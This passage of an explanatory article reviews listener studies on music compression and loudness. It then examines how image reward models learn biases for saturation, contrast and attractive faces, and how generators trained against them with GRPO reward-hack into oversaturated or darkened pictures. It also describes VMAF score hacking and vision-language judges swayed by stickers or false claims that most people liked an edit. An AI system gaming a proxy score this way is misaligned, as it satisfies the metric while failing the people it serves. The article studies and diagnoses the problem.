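Loudness normalisation, the automatic adjustment in the last step of the example, removes most of that advantage. The audio software company iZotope measured Billie Eilish's "Birds of a Feather" at −9.3 LUFS, with peaks at about −0.4 dB. At the default setting, the service would turn it down by 4.7 dB, leaving its peaks at about −5 dB. The producers could have used those 5 dB for louder drum hits at the same overall loudness.

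Normalisation doesn't always make tracks equally loud, though. Spotify doesn't apply it in its web player or on third-party devices such as televisions and speakers. By default, it also won't raise a quiet track so far that its peaks come within 1 dB of the ceiling. In Spotify's example, a track at −20 LUFS with peaks at −5 dBFS rises only to −16 LUFS, 2 dB below the target. Some compression would let that track reach the target. Paying subscribers can choose a "Loud" setting of −11 LUFS, at which Spotify applies a limiter to quiet, dynamic tracks.

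These gaps give engineers some reason to compress quiet, dynamic music, but they hardly explain masters as loud as −9 LUFS. Ronan suggests that the benefits outweigh any damage to the sound for the people who keep asking for such recordings. That may be right, but people would also ask for them out of habit and fear of sounding weaker than a competitor, even if no listener liked the result.

### What a difference in level does to preferences

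Louder music can sound better partly because the ear is less sensitive to low and high frequencies than to those in the middle, and this difference shrinks as the level rises. Turning music up therefore brings out the bass and treble as well as making everything louder. A listener may describe the result as fuller or clearer without realising that only the volume has changed.

One experiment directly compared the effects of level and compression by testing listeners' preferences with loudness-matched music and with music that kept the level difference produced by heavy compression. A difference of 10 dB significantly influenced their preferences, whereas the audible cues of compression were arguably weak. *The Role of Compression in the Subjective Evaluation of Music Quality* (Borup and Zabbal, 2014) gives the rule of thumb that a 10 dB increase roughly doubles perceived loudness. Most neighbouring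 songs on a playlist differ by much less, so the result doesn't show how strongly a difference of 1 or 2 dB would affect people's choices.

A more detailed experiment by Naomi Croghan, Kathryn Arehart and James Kates varied the amount of limiting in small steps, with and without loudness matching. *Perceived Quality of Recorded Music Processed through Compression Hearing Aids* (Croghan, 2013) gives the full account. The participants were 24 adults with normal hearing. Fourteen were musicians with at least seven years of training, three of whom had audio recording experience, and ten described themselves as non-musicians.

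The researchers used 13-second excerpts from a rock song and a Mozart overture, neither of which had been through a limiter. They made five limited versions of each by lowering the threshold in steps, and the limiter automatically added gain to make up for the lost peaks. In the unmatched condition, this gain made the limited versions louder. In the matched condition, the researchers adjusted all six versions of each excerpt to nearly the same average loudness, as estimated by a model of hearing. The table gives the figures for the rock song. Levels are in decibels of sound pressure at the headphones, and the first column of numbers is calculated from the threshold and the original peak level of −4 dBFS.

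| Threshold | Taken off the highest peak | Level, unmatched | Level, matched | Crest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limiting | 0 dB | 54.3 dB | 65.6 dB | 9.9 dB |
| −8 dBFS | 4 dB | 62.2 dB | 65.6 dB | 10.0 dB |
| −12 dBFS | 8 dB | 65.9 dB | 65.7 dB | 9.6 dB |
| −16 dBFS | 12 dB | 68.4 dB | 64.6 dB | 8.4 dB |
| −20 dBFS | 16 dB | 69.5 dB | 64.5 dB | 7.8 dB |
| −24 dBFS | 20 dB | 69.7 dB | 64.0 dB | 7.6 dB |

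Listeners heard every pair of versions in both orders. They said which version they preferred and whether they preferred it slightly, moderately or much. They also judged loudness, pleasantness and dynamic range. In total, each person made 480 comparisons over about six hours.

In the unmatched condition, average preference for the rock song rose until the threshold reached −12 dBFS and then stayed about level. For the Mozart, listeners preferred a little limiting to none, but heavier limiting lowered their ratings. The loudest versions were probably not uncomfortably loud, because 70 dB is no higher than the levels people choose for listening to music.

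The mildest setting is the most informative because it raised the level of the rock song by 8 dB but hardly changed the crest factor. (The change would have been larger if the researchers had calculated the crest factor from the highest peak, but they used a slightly lower level that brief spikes barely affect.) Listeners who preferred this version to the original were therefore responding to an almost pure increase in volume.

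Loudness also affected judgements of other qualities. When asked which version of the rock song had the larger changes in loudness, non-musicians tended to choose the more heavily limited versions, even though limiting had made the changes smaller. Musicians made the same mistake when the limiting was mild, but their ratings of dynamic range fell when it was heavier. Votes on the clarity or quality of audio clips could likewise reflect a preference for louder sound if the clips are not matched for loudness.

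The averages hide large differences between people. For the rock song, 14 of the 24 listeners had a favourite amount of limiting and disliked any more than that, nine preferred each louder version to the one before, and one preferred no limiting. For the Mozart, the numbers were 16, three and five. Musical training, recording experience, age, gender and weekly hours of listening did not significantly predict which pattern a person followed. The nine who always preferred the louder rock song are the best evidence that some people will accept severe limiting to get louder sound. They could also have liked the limited sound itself, because in this condition the louder versions were also the more limited ones.

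### What remains when loudness is matched

When the versions were equally loud, mild limiting no longer had an advantage. Listeners in Croghan's experiment rated the rock song about the same with no limiting and with thresholds of −8 and −12 dBFS, but liked it less as the limiting grew heavier beyond that. Their ratings of the Mozart started to fall after −8 dBFS.

Across the whole range of settings, the amount of limiting had a large effect on preference. Partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size, is about 0.56 for rock and 0.61 for classical music when calculated from the reported F-values, so limiting explained more than half of the variation in preference scores. In the unmatched condition, the figures are 0.47 and 0.19. Much of the effect comes from the heaviest settings, which were close to commercial practice for pop music. The rock song ended at an average level of −5.4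 dBFS, close to the loudest of five commercial rock and pop recordings from 2006 to 2011, which ranged from −8.2 to −5.7 dBFS.

The loudness matching was imperfect in a way that favoured the less compressed versions. Listeners still judged the heavily limited versions to be quieter, and at the three heaviest settings the rock song measured 1.0 to 1.6 dB lower than the original. People can typically detect changes of 0.5 to 1 dB, so some of the dislike of heavy limiting may have been a preference for slightly louder sound. This problem is hard to avoid because two recordings with different crest factors can't have both the same average level and the same peaks. An experimenter has to choose which measure of loudness to equalise, and that measure may not match the loudness listeners hear.

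The result for commercial recordings was less clear. *Perceptual Effects of Dynamic Range Compression in Popular Music Recordings* (Hjortkjær and Walther-Hansen, 2014) compared original releases of popular songs with later, more compressed remasters. According to *Listener preferences for alternative dynamic-range-compressed audio configurations* (Campbell, Paterson and van der Linde, 2017), 22 university music students heard 15 pairs of loudness-matched clips, each pair twice, and could replay them as often as they liked. The students chose the original 54.4 per cent of the time, which did not differ significantly from chance (p = 0.12). They also rated the two versions about equally for perceived depth.

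This result does not rule out a mild preference for the originals, especially with so few listeners. Remastering can also change the tonal balance and stereo effect of a recording, and listeners may have liked those changes enough to offset any harm from compression. The students may have already known some of the songs.

Campbell and colleagues avoided both problems by making all their versions from one unfamiliar ten-second recording of a pop band. They recruited 130 people with an average age of 22. Thirty-four were taking music or audio courses, but these students had no specific training in compression or in judging audio quality. The researchers made one uncompressed version and 12 compressed ones, which combined three choices:

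- The ratio was either 1.8:1, which they called compression, or 10:1, which they called limiting.
- The threshold was either −9.9 dBFS (moderate) or −14.8 dBFS (heavy).
- They processed each instrument separately, each of three groups of instruments, or the complete mix.

The 13 versions were nearly equal in loudness, with a standard deviation of 0.09 LUFS. Each listener compared one assigned version with all 13, including itself, and finished in under five minutes. The comparisons produced 1,690 choices.

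The choices differed from chance overall (chi-squared = 64.28 with 12 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). After a correction for multiple comparisons, only two versions differed from chance. Listeners chose the one with heavy compression of each instrument more often, and the one with heavy limiting of the complete mix less often. The chi-squared value implies that the versions' win rates typically differed from 50 per cent by about ten percentage points, a modest effect. The test treats all 1,690 choices as independent, but each person made 13 of them against the same version, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

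The label "heavy" can mislead, because the most successful "heavy" version reduced the highest peaks less than "moderate" limiting did. With a threshold of −14.8 dBFS, its 1.8:1 ratio lowers a full-scale peak by 6.6 dB, while a 10:1 ratio lowers it by 13.3 dB. The "moderate" limiting lowers such a peak by 8.9 dB.

The effect of compression also depends on where the engineer applies it. A compressor on the complete mix responds to the combined signal, so a loud bass drum can make it turn down the singer too, whereas a compressor on the drum alone affects only the drum. Compressing the complete mix can also produce new frequencies from the interaction of several instruments.

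In Campbell and colleagues' experiment, listeners chose the uncompressed version and each of the moderately compressed versions about as often as chance would predict. These results don't establish the paper's conclusion that listeners prefer moderate compression to none. They better support the narrower claim that people dislike heavy limiting of a whole mix and may like gentler compression of its parts.

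In 2014, Taylor and Martens tested a wider range of settings. Their listeners chose among seven levels of compression, matched for loudness, for each of five pieces in different genres. Preferences varied from piece to piece. They also depended considerably on age group, and perhaps on the listeners' exposure to different genres. So no single amount of compression represents popular taste, and averaging preferences over several genres could give a setting that suits none of them.

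### Whether untrained listeners can hear the compression

A result near 50 per cent can mean that people like two versions equally, or that they can't tell them apart. When a pair was repeated, the students in Hjortkjær and Walther-Hansen's experiment changed their preference 46 per cent of the time. People choosing at random would change it half the time, so most of these choices were probably close to guesses.

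*The perception of hyper-compression by untrained listeners* (Ronan, Ward and Sazdov, 2016) used an ABX test to measure whether people could hear compression. A listener hears version A, version B and then X, a copy of one of them, and has to say which one X matches. The answer doesn't depend on which version the listener prefers, and someone who hears no difference will be right about half the time. The 49 untrained listeners did no better than chance at detecting up to 12 dB of limiting. Those more likely to use music to change their mood or relieve boredom did significantly worse. Ronan and colleagues think this inability to hear the difference explains why earlier preference tests were inconclusive.

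Borup and Zabbal came to a similar view in their master's thesis at Aalborg University. They played listeners music from four genres, uncompressed and at two degrees of compression, with the loudness matched. The listeners rated the versions on four attributes and had difficulty telling them apart. Borup and Zabbal concluded that the audible cues had been the differences in loudness, which the matching had removed.

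Mastering engineers are better at hearing heavy compression, though they find it difficult too. In *The perception of hyper-compression by mastering engineers* (2017), 20 engineers took an ABX test and correctly distinguished 17 of 24 conditions on average. Their ability to hear the limiting depended on the crest factor of the music. Ronan likewise found that the choice of music significantly affects how audible the faults are.

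These detection results are compatible with the dislike of heavy limiting in the preference experiments because the amounts of limiting differed. Ratings for the loudness-matched rock song fell only when the limiter took about 12 dB or more off the highest peaks, and the version that Campbell's listeners avoided could lose about 13 dB from a peak at full scale. The ABX test with untrained listeners used at most 12 dB. Ordinary listeners may well start to hear limiting at around these amounts for pop and rock, and at lower amounts for classical music, although different limiters and recordings make the numbers only roughly comparable. Croghan's listeners also had hours of practice, and more than half were musicians. Some people in a group may be able to hear the difference even when the group's result is at chance.

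### When compression itself might help

The strongest practical argument for compression is that it helps people hear music over background noise. In a car, the engine can drown out the quiet passages of a symphony, and turning up the volume enough to hear them may make the loud passages uncomfortable. Ronan and colleagues describe experiments by Wagenaars, published in 1986, in which listeners moderately preferred compressed music, but only in noisy conditions. In quieter conditions, more compression lowered the perceived quality.

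Taylor and Miranda (2016), in *Hyper-Compression, Environmental Noise and Preferences for the Ear Bud Listening*, found no evidence that people using earbuds in noise prefer modern pop to be heavily compressed. They suggest that contemporary music probably has too small a dynamic range to need it. If a song's quietest passage is only a few decibels below its loudest, train noise will drown out both or neither.

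Familiarity may also create a taste for compression. Campbell and colleagues raise this possibility and describe a 1950s experiment in which Kirk tested the frequency ranges that 210 college students preferred. The students initially preferred recordings with some of the bass and treble removed, much like the radio of the time. One group then attended thirteen 40-minute sessions of full-range recordings and afterwards chose such recordings significantly more often. Another group listened to recordings with a very narrow range and came to prefer those. People who grew up with heavily limited pop could have acquired a taste for it in the same way, which would fit the differences between age groups that Taylor and Martens observed. Testing this would require repeating Kirk's experiment with compression, giving one group several weeks of dynamic recordings and another several weeks of limited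 ones, all at the same loudness.

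## How image scorers learn these tastes

A scorer can reward garish colour even if everyone whose votes trained it dislikes such colour, because it also scores pictures unlike any they voted on.

### Extending a mild taste in a straight line

Suppose that people's liking for a picture, its true utility, depends on saturation s, where 1 is the original and 1.1 means 10 per cent more:

u(s) = −10(s − 1.2)²

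Liking peaks at 1.2, the level that viewers rated highest in the chroma experiment by Kuijsters and colleagues. The coefficient of 10, which sets how quickly liking falls away from the peak, is invented. The original has a utility of −0.4 and the version at 1.1 has −0.1. In the Bradley–Terry model, that difference of 0.3 means about 57 per cent of voters choose the more colourful version.

Suppose a reward model learns only from votes on this pair, and its score follows a straight line as saturation rises. A slope of 3 fits the votes perfectly, because 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The table compares the line's predictions with how voters would choose.

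| Saturation | Score on the line, relative to the original | Predicted share preferring it to the original | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.3 | 57% | 57% |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 65% | 60% |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 77% | 50% |
| 1.6 | 1.8 | 86% | 23% |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 95% | 0.2% |

The line is nearly right at s = 1.2. At s = 2, double the original saturation, it predicts that the picture will win easily, but voters would choose it only about once in 400 comparisons. The score has no upper limit, so it would be higher still at s = 3.

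The example assumes that all voters share one taste and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, that the two pictures differ only in saturation, and that nobody voted on pictures with saturation outside the range 1.0 to 1.1. The straight line is the least realistic assumption, since a neural network can learn curves. But with no votes above 1.1, the data don't determine the curve's shape there. The network's score might keep rising, level off or fall, depending on its design and on what it learned before it was trained on votes.

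Votes on a wider range would correct the fit. Suppose the same number of people also compare the original with a version at 1.4. They split evenly, because both versions are 0.2 from the peak. A model that can learn a curve αs + βs² matches both results only if α = 24 and β = −10, and that curve peaks at 1.2, as true utility does.

A straight line still fails with the wider votes. Its best-fitting slope drops to about 0.18, so it still predicts a narrow win for s = 2. If people compare the original with s = 2 instead of s = 1.4, the best-fitting slope becomes about −3.9, and the line predicts that 98 per cent of voters would prefer a completely grey picture to the original. So the votes have to cover both sides of the peak, and the model has to be able to represent a peak.

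### VMAF, an earlier score that rewarded contrast

Video engineers ran into this problem before PickScore or ImageReward existed. VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion), which Netflix developed with the University of Southern California, estimates the quality of a processed video by comparing it with the original. It combines several measurements of detail and movement using a regression fitted to viewers' average ratings. Developers of video compression software use VMAF to compare their products, so they have a reason to look for ways to raise their scores.

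In *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019), Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues tested unsharp masking, a sharpening method, and histogram equalisation, which raises contrast by spreading out the brightness values. They looked for settings that increased VMAF while hardly changing SSIM, an older measure of similarity to the original. On a time-lapse video of a bay, histogram equalisation raised VMAF from 68 to 74, while SSIM fell from 0.88 to 0.86. On a video of a running crowd, sharpening brought no gain. No viewers rated the videos, so the higher scores could in principle have reflected better-looking videos.

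*Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021) added a test with viewers. First, an automated search on 618 videos found the settings of each method that raised VMAF most. The most effective method was CLAHE, the region-by-region contrast method also used in Kadyrova and Pedersen's experiment. It raised scores by a median of 50 per cent and a maximum of 219 per cent. An identical copy of a video scores about 100, so a version processed with CLAHE could score three times as high. The regression was evidently still adding points far beyond the range its scale was meant to cover.

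The researchers then showed pairs of clips, made from six of the videos, to 114 people recruited online. When choosing between an original and a processed version, people picked the original 58 per cent of the time, although processing had raised VMAF by 46 per cent on average. The size of the gain also didn't predict which processing people would like. They rated one tone-mapping method highest and a combination of sharpening and gamma correction (a curve that mainly shifts the midtones) lowest, though the two raised VMAF by similar amounts, 37 and 35 points on average.

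Whether people like an adjustment can depend on its strength, and CLAHE is a likely example. Kadyrova and Pedersen's untrained viewers mildly preferred CLAHE pictures to the originals, but in the VMAF experiment picture quality fell in most of the cases where the score rose by more than 50. The pictures and settings differed, but the likeliest explanation is that people like moderate CLAHE and that the search for high VMAF scores used much stronger settings.

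Netflix responded to the early findings with VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"), a version meant to ignore any benefit from enhancement. Siniukov and colleagues found that gamma correction with sharpening still raised its scores by about 6 per cent on average and by up to 23.6 per cent, with gains of more than 5 per cent on 15 of 22 videos. These gains are much smaller than before, so the change partly worked. Scorers for generated pictures have a harder task than VMAF because they have no original to compare with.

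### Whose ratings the LAION-Aesthetics predictor learned from

A score can overshoot people's taste through extrapolation, but the votes may also come from an unusual group of people. Taylor and colleagues traced the history of the LAION-Aesthetics predictor through its code, its datasets, a blog post and an unlisted YouTube video. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, made the predictor alone. He chose its design by looking at the results, and by his own account he included each of its three datasets just once, because that suited his "subjective taste".

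| Dataset | Images | Average ratings per image | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 210 | Members of a photography contest website |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4 per cent of SAC's ratings, an average of roughly 3,000 each. Most pictures in SAC and LAION-Logos have a single rating. If every image had the same weight in training, one volunteer's rating of a SAC picture counted about as much as the combined ratings of 200 photographers for an AVA picture.

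These people are a poor match for the untrained judges in the viewing experiments. Many of the contest photographers had presumably practised judging pictures, even if few had formal training. The SAC volunteers were probably untrained, but according to the dataset's documentation they were mostly open-source AI developers and enthusiasts, whose taste would lean towards fantasy and science. The predictor therefore combines the preferences of two kinds of hobbyist, and what it rewards can't be taken as the general public's taste.

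The predictor learned from each picture's average rating, which hides disagreement among voters. Suppose half the voters give one photograph a 5 and the rest give it a 6, while half give another photograph a 2 and the rest give it a 9. Both average 5.5, so the predictor learns to score them alike. AVA includes the full spread of votes for this reason, and the pictures in it that people disagreed about most tended to be unconventional. Averaging would also hide disagreement about an intensely coloured photograph that some people love and others hate.

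Averaging across contests also removed the context of each vote. Members of the site voted on how good a photograph was for a given theme, and photographs for themes such as fear tended to get lower marks. If those photographs were also darker and less colourful than the rest, the predictor could have learned to mark down dark, muted pictures in general, though nobody has tested this directly.

The audit also gives some evidence against a simple reward for vivid colour. Taylor and colleagues scored 81,444 works from the online art encyclopedia WikiArt. Impressionist and Realist pictures had median scores of about 5.9, while Pop Art, which often uses saturated colour, had a median of 5.05. Pop Art also differs from Impressionist landscapes in subject and style, so this comparison can't rule out that more colour raises the score of a given picture. But it suggests that the predictor responds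 more strongly to whether a picture looks like a realistic landscape, city or portrait.

### HPS v2 and PickScore pull in opposite directions

*Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that two of the best-known scorers differ in whether they reward vivid colour, which suggests that scorers do not simply absorb a general human liking for it. The researchers worked on inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. For each prompt, the generator made 16 candidates, a scorer rated them, and the researchers trained the generator to prefer the highest-rated candidate to the lowest. They repeated this with nine scorers and kept the other training settings the same.

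Shen and colleagues concluded from example pictures that generators trained on HPS v2's choices produced bright, detailed pictures with vivid colours, while those trained on PickScore's choices produced dimmer, simpler and more muted ones. In the follow-up *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 rate the pictures' brightness, composition and colour.

| Generator | Quality rated | Trained on HPS v2 | Trained on PickScore | Difference |
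|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | Brightness | 79.2 | 73.5 | 5.7 |
| BrushNet | Composition | 83.0 | 75.0 | 8.0 |
| BrushNet | Colour | 81.3 | 70.6 | 10.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Brightness | 76.6 | 76.1 | 0.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Composition | 74.5 | 73.5 | 1.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Colour | 71.0 | 69.8 | 1.2 |

The differences go in the same direction in all six rows, but they are eight to eleven times as large for BrushNet as for FLUX.1 Fill. HPS v2's bias had a pleasing effect on FLUX.1 Fill's plain pictures, but it made BrushNet's, which were already vibrant, unnaturally vivid and too bright. With more training data, the scores of HPS v2's pictures on the public scorers kept rising, but GPT-4's ratings of them got worse in the later stages. A ranking that averaged all the scorers gave results between those of HPS v2 and PickScore.

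The ratings don't include the generators before training, so they show that PickScore led to less colour than HPS v2 did, but not that it reduced colour. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) provides better evidence that it did. After reinforcement learning on PickScore, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had 0.55 times its original colour energy, which is the summed variance of chroma. The spread of its colours, the square root of that variance, shrank by about a quarter. Giving the original generator's pictures the same overall colours and tones as the trained one's recovered only 8 per cent of the gain in PickScore, so the loss of colour may have been mostly a side effect of other changes that raised the score.

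To find the source of the difference, Yuan and colleagues examined the votes used to train the scorers. They had GPT-4 rate the winning and losing pictures in 1,000 pairs from each scorer's training data. In the HPS v2 data, winning pictures scored higher than losing ones by 4.1 points for colour, 3.6 for composition and 1.4 for brightness. In Pick-a-Pic, the gaps were −0.2, 0.2 and 0.0.

This explains well why HPS v2 rewards vivid pictures, but it explains PickScore less well. Voters indifferent to colour should produce a scorer that is indifferent to it, and a gap of −0.2 is too small to account for a taste for muted pictures. The near-zero gap is also surprising, because viewers in laboratories often preferred some extra colour. Perhaps Pick-a-Pic's users were mainly checking whether a picture matched the prompt they had just typed. Some may also have liked more colour and others less,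 which would cancel out in the average.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, propose a mechanism that could explain a taste for simple pictures. PickScore starts from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions. CLIP's score rises with the information that the picture and the prompt share, but falls as the total information in the picture grows:

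score ≈ shared information / √(information in the prompt × information in the picture)

If a prompt contains 4 units of information and a picture shows exactly those 4, the score is 4/√(4 × 4) = 1. If a richer picture shows the same 4 units plus 5 more of texture, light and background, its score is 4/√(4 × 9), or about 0.67. The richer picture scores a third lower because of details the user might well enjoy.

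HPS v2 also starts from CLIP, so this mechanism can't explain the contrast between the two scorers unless the votes behind HPS v2 were strong enough to reverse it. Another difficulty is that, in the paper's own results, training on human votes apparently removed much of the penalty from both scorers. The researchers paired ordinary pictures with richer ones made from more elaborate prompts. CLIP scored the richer picture higher only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for PickScore and 72 per cent for HPS v2. When Ba and colleagues trained a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on each scorer, PickScore added detail but distorted colours, while HPS v2 mainly changed the tone. The inpainting experiments found the opposite for detail. The difference between the two scorers in colour looks real, but their supposed tastes in composition may depend on the generator.

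### Attractive faces, and the wording of the question

A scorer's taste can also depend on what the people who judged its training images thought they were judging. Pick-a-Pic users were told to click the image they personally preferred. The instructions for the HPS data combined personal aesthetic appeal with image quality and faithfulness to the prompt. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), ImageReward's annotators rated each picture separately for faithfulness, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the set.

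Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested the effect of such wording on 47 people. Each participant ranked the faces in 20 sets of four, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference". The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Participants later rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

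The analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, which should be about equally realistic. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether they were asked about fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger for aesthetics (p = 0.028). The evidence for the general tendency is much stronger than the evidence for the effect of wording, which needs a larger replication because the study had 47 participants and the p-value is close to the usual threshold.

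The researchers then audited the scorers. They used an image-editing model to change 100 photographs of faces, varying one of 40 attributes at a time, such as hair colour, make-up or attractiveness, by four amounts, which produced 16,000 pictures. They scored these with five preference models (ImageReward, PickScore, MPS, HPS v2.1 and HPSv3) and two controls (CLIP and the LAION-Aesthetics predictor), and calculated how strongly the amount of each edit correlated with the score.

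Attractiveness correlated with scores more strongly than any other attribute for four of the five preference models: 0.68 for HPS v2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. It ranked fourth for ImageReward, at 0.30, and was not among the top five for either control. Attractiveness is harder to edit in isolation than saturation, because a model that makes a face more attractive may also smooth the skin or improve the lighting. But HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness (0.35) in two sets of real, unedited photographs, so faults in the editing can't be the whole explanation.

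CLIP is a fair control because it learned from captions, not preferences. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor is a poor control because it learned from people's ratings of how much they liked a picture, although the study describes it as not trained on human preference data. It shows no clear attractiveness bias, so a scorer can learn from human liking without acquiring this bias. The predictor may lack a clear bias because most of its training pictures were contest photographs rather than competing versions of a generated scene.

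ImageReward's low correlation fits the idea that careful instructions help, but ImageReward also differs from the other scorers in its architecture and training pictures. The experiment on people is better evidence for the effect of wording because it changed only the wording.

The bias was strong enough to override a prompt. Mannering and colleagues gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPS v2.1 score. Predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

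PickScore and HPS v2 led to opposite results for colour, but PickScore and HPS v2.1 have nearly the same attractiveness bias, evidently because both sets of voters liked attractive faces. The difference in colour may come from differences between the pictures that people compared, and it doesn't mean that one scorer ignores taste altogether. If one generator in a dataset makes pictures that are both better drawn and more colourful, it will win most votes, and the scorer can learn to reward colour even if no voter cared about it.

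### Changing one property at a time

Measuring the effect of colour alone requires edits that change nothing else in the picture. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, made such edits to 210 real photographs of faces and scored the results with four models. The main purpose was to test for skin-tone bias, but for comparison Xu also changed the lightness of everything except the skin, rotated all hues, and blurred the whole picture. Each figure in the table summarises how far the edits lowered the score, so a negative figure means that the edited pictures scored higher than the originals.

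| Scorer | Lightness of background | Hue | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.436 |
| PickScore | 0.108 | 0.095 | −0.354 |
| ImageReward | 0.010 | −0.040 | 0.162 |
| HPS v2 | −0.002 | −0.004 | −0.013 |

Scores from the LAION-Aesthetics predictor and PickScore peaked near the background's original lightness and fell when it was made lighter or darker, at least for changes of up to 15 on CIELAB's scale from 0 to 100. PickScore also gave strongly blurred faces higher scores than sharp ones, which is the opposite of a taste for sharpening. A generator could exploit this by making its pictures softer.

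Xu calls HPS v2 practically insensitive to changes in skin lightness and reports that none of the other edits lowered its score. The HPS v2 figures in the table also look negligible, but they appear to be raw scores, which cover a very narrow range. In the attractiveness audit, HPS v2.1 scores for pictures made by one generator from one prompt had a standard deviation of 0.009 to 0.018. The 0.013 change for blur is about that large, so blur may affect HPS v2 scores too.

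The results also depended on whether the faces were real. On real photographs, the LAION-Aesthetics predictor's score fell by similar amounts for lighter and darker skin. On faces from the generator SDXL, the score rose as the skin got darker. Xu reasonably regards the real photographs as the better test of demographic bias, but generated pictures are the relevant ones for predicting what training would do to a generator.

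None of these edits changed saturation. Most tests that did change it have looked at vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture and which developers increasingly use as judges and sources of reward. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) asked five such judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to rate edited photographs from 1 to 10. They then altered the photographs in ways that checks had found did not affect the quality of the edit, such as changing the saturation or brightness or applying an aesthetic filter.

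Extra saturation never changed a judge's rating by more than asking again about the same picture did. For example, GPT-5.5's rating of editing quality changed by an average of 0.7 points with the extra colour, but by about 1 point when it was asked again. Saturation also had little effect when judges chose between two pictures. A small sticker on the picture had a larger effect than any adjustment to the whole image, and a false claim that most people liked the edit raised every judge's ratings.

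This result is reassuring about moderate colour changes, but it has two limits. Huang and colleagues note that noise could hide a small but consistent upward shift. They also deliberately kept the changes mild enough to be harmless, so the test doesn't show how the judges would respond to the extreme colours an optimiser might produce.

An earlier study, *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025), reported that brightness changes, gamma correction and face-beautifying filters could inflate judges' scores. But as Huang and colleagues point out, it didn't check whether these changes affected the quality of the images. Brightening a dim picture may improve it, in which case a higher score is correct.

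*Lost in Read-out* (2026) compared vision-language models with people on two collections of photographs that viewers had rated for quality. In one collection, people's ratings had almost no correlation with colourfulness (−0.02) and a strong one with sharpness (0.60). All five models gave more credit for colourfulness, and less for sharpness, than people did. A small predictor trained on the models' internal activity showed less of this bias in its quality estimates, so the models had better information about quality than their answers reflected.

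That seems to conflict with the weak effect of saturation in the editing test, but the two studies measured different things. Colourful photographs tend to show flowers, sunsets and festivals, and a model may rate these highly because of the subject. Adding saturation to a picture doesn't change its subject. If that explains the difference, the models are biased more towards attractive scenes than towards strong colour itself. Testing this would require graded saturation edits, from well below the original to well above the level people like best, and human ratings of the same pictures.

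HPSv3 builds on a vision-language model, and Ma and colleagues report that training on it gives more natural saturation than training on earlier scorers. It can still reward colour when the prompt rules it out. In an example from *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), the prompt asked for a black-and-white image, but HPSv3 scored a colour picture 10.95 and a black-and-white one 9.28. The two pictures may have differed in other ways, and one example can't show how common the error is. But the system trained on HPSv3 in that paper also learned to favour attractive pictures over following the prompt.

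## What happens when image generators are optimised against these scores

Three research groups each trained a different image generator to raise its HPS score, and all three generators produced oversaturated pictures. Training with other scorers led to other faults, with one making pictures unnaturally dark and others making them simple, blurry or overly smooth. This suggests that the scorer is the main cause of the vivid colour. However, guidance, a setting that strengthens the influence of the prompt, can make pictures just as garish without any reward training.

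### One step of reinforcement learning

Most current image generators start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps. A widely used reinforcement-learning method for them is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Like other such methods, it generates a group of pictures for a prompt, scores them and updates the generator, but it normalises the scores before the update. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation to get the picture's advantage. The update makes the choices that led to pictures with a positive advantage more probable, and those that led to pictures with a negative advantage less probable.

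A cap on the size of each update, and often a penalty for straying from the original generator, keep the changes small.

Suppose four pictures of a harbour receive almost identical rewards. Their average is 0.3015 and their standard deviation is about 0.00112.

| Picture | Reward | Difference from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | −0.0015 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.301 | −0.0005 | −0.45 |
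| C | 0.302 | 0.0005 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.303 | 0.0015 | 1.34 |

Rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would give the same advantages. Normalisation discards the size of the gaps between rewards, so trivial differences train the generator as strongly as large ones.

However, a gap of 0.001 matters on some scorers. *NormGuard* (Pan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an entire training run raised the average HPS v2 score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium only from 0.289 to 0.308. Random errors in small gaps also do limited harm, because they mostly cancel over thousands of groups. But if picture D wins every time because it is slightly more colourful, the generator gets the same strong push towards colour in every group.

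### Rising scores and collapsing pictures

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the amplified gap an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO* and blame it for much of the reward hacking in image generators. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an openly available generator, on 5,000 prompts with eight pictures per group, and varied the reward between runs.

With HPS v2 as the reward, the score kept rising, but the pictures collapsed into severe oversaturation at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that scores one picture at a time, the score also rose, but the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. Combining HPS v2 with CLIP reduced the oversaturation but did not remove it.

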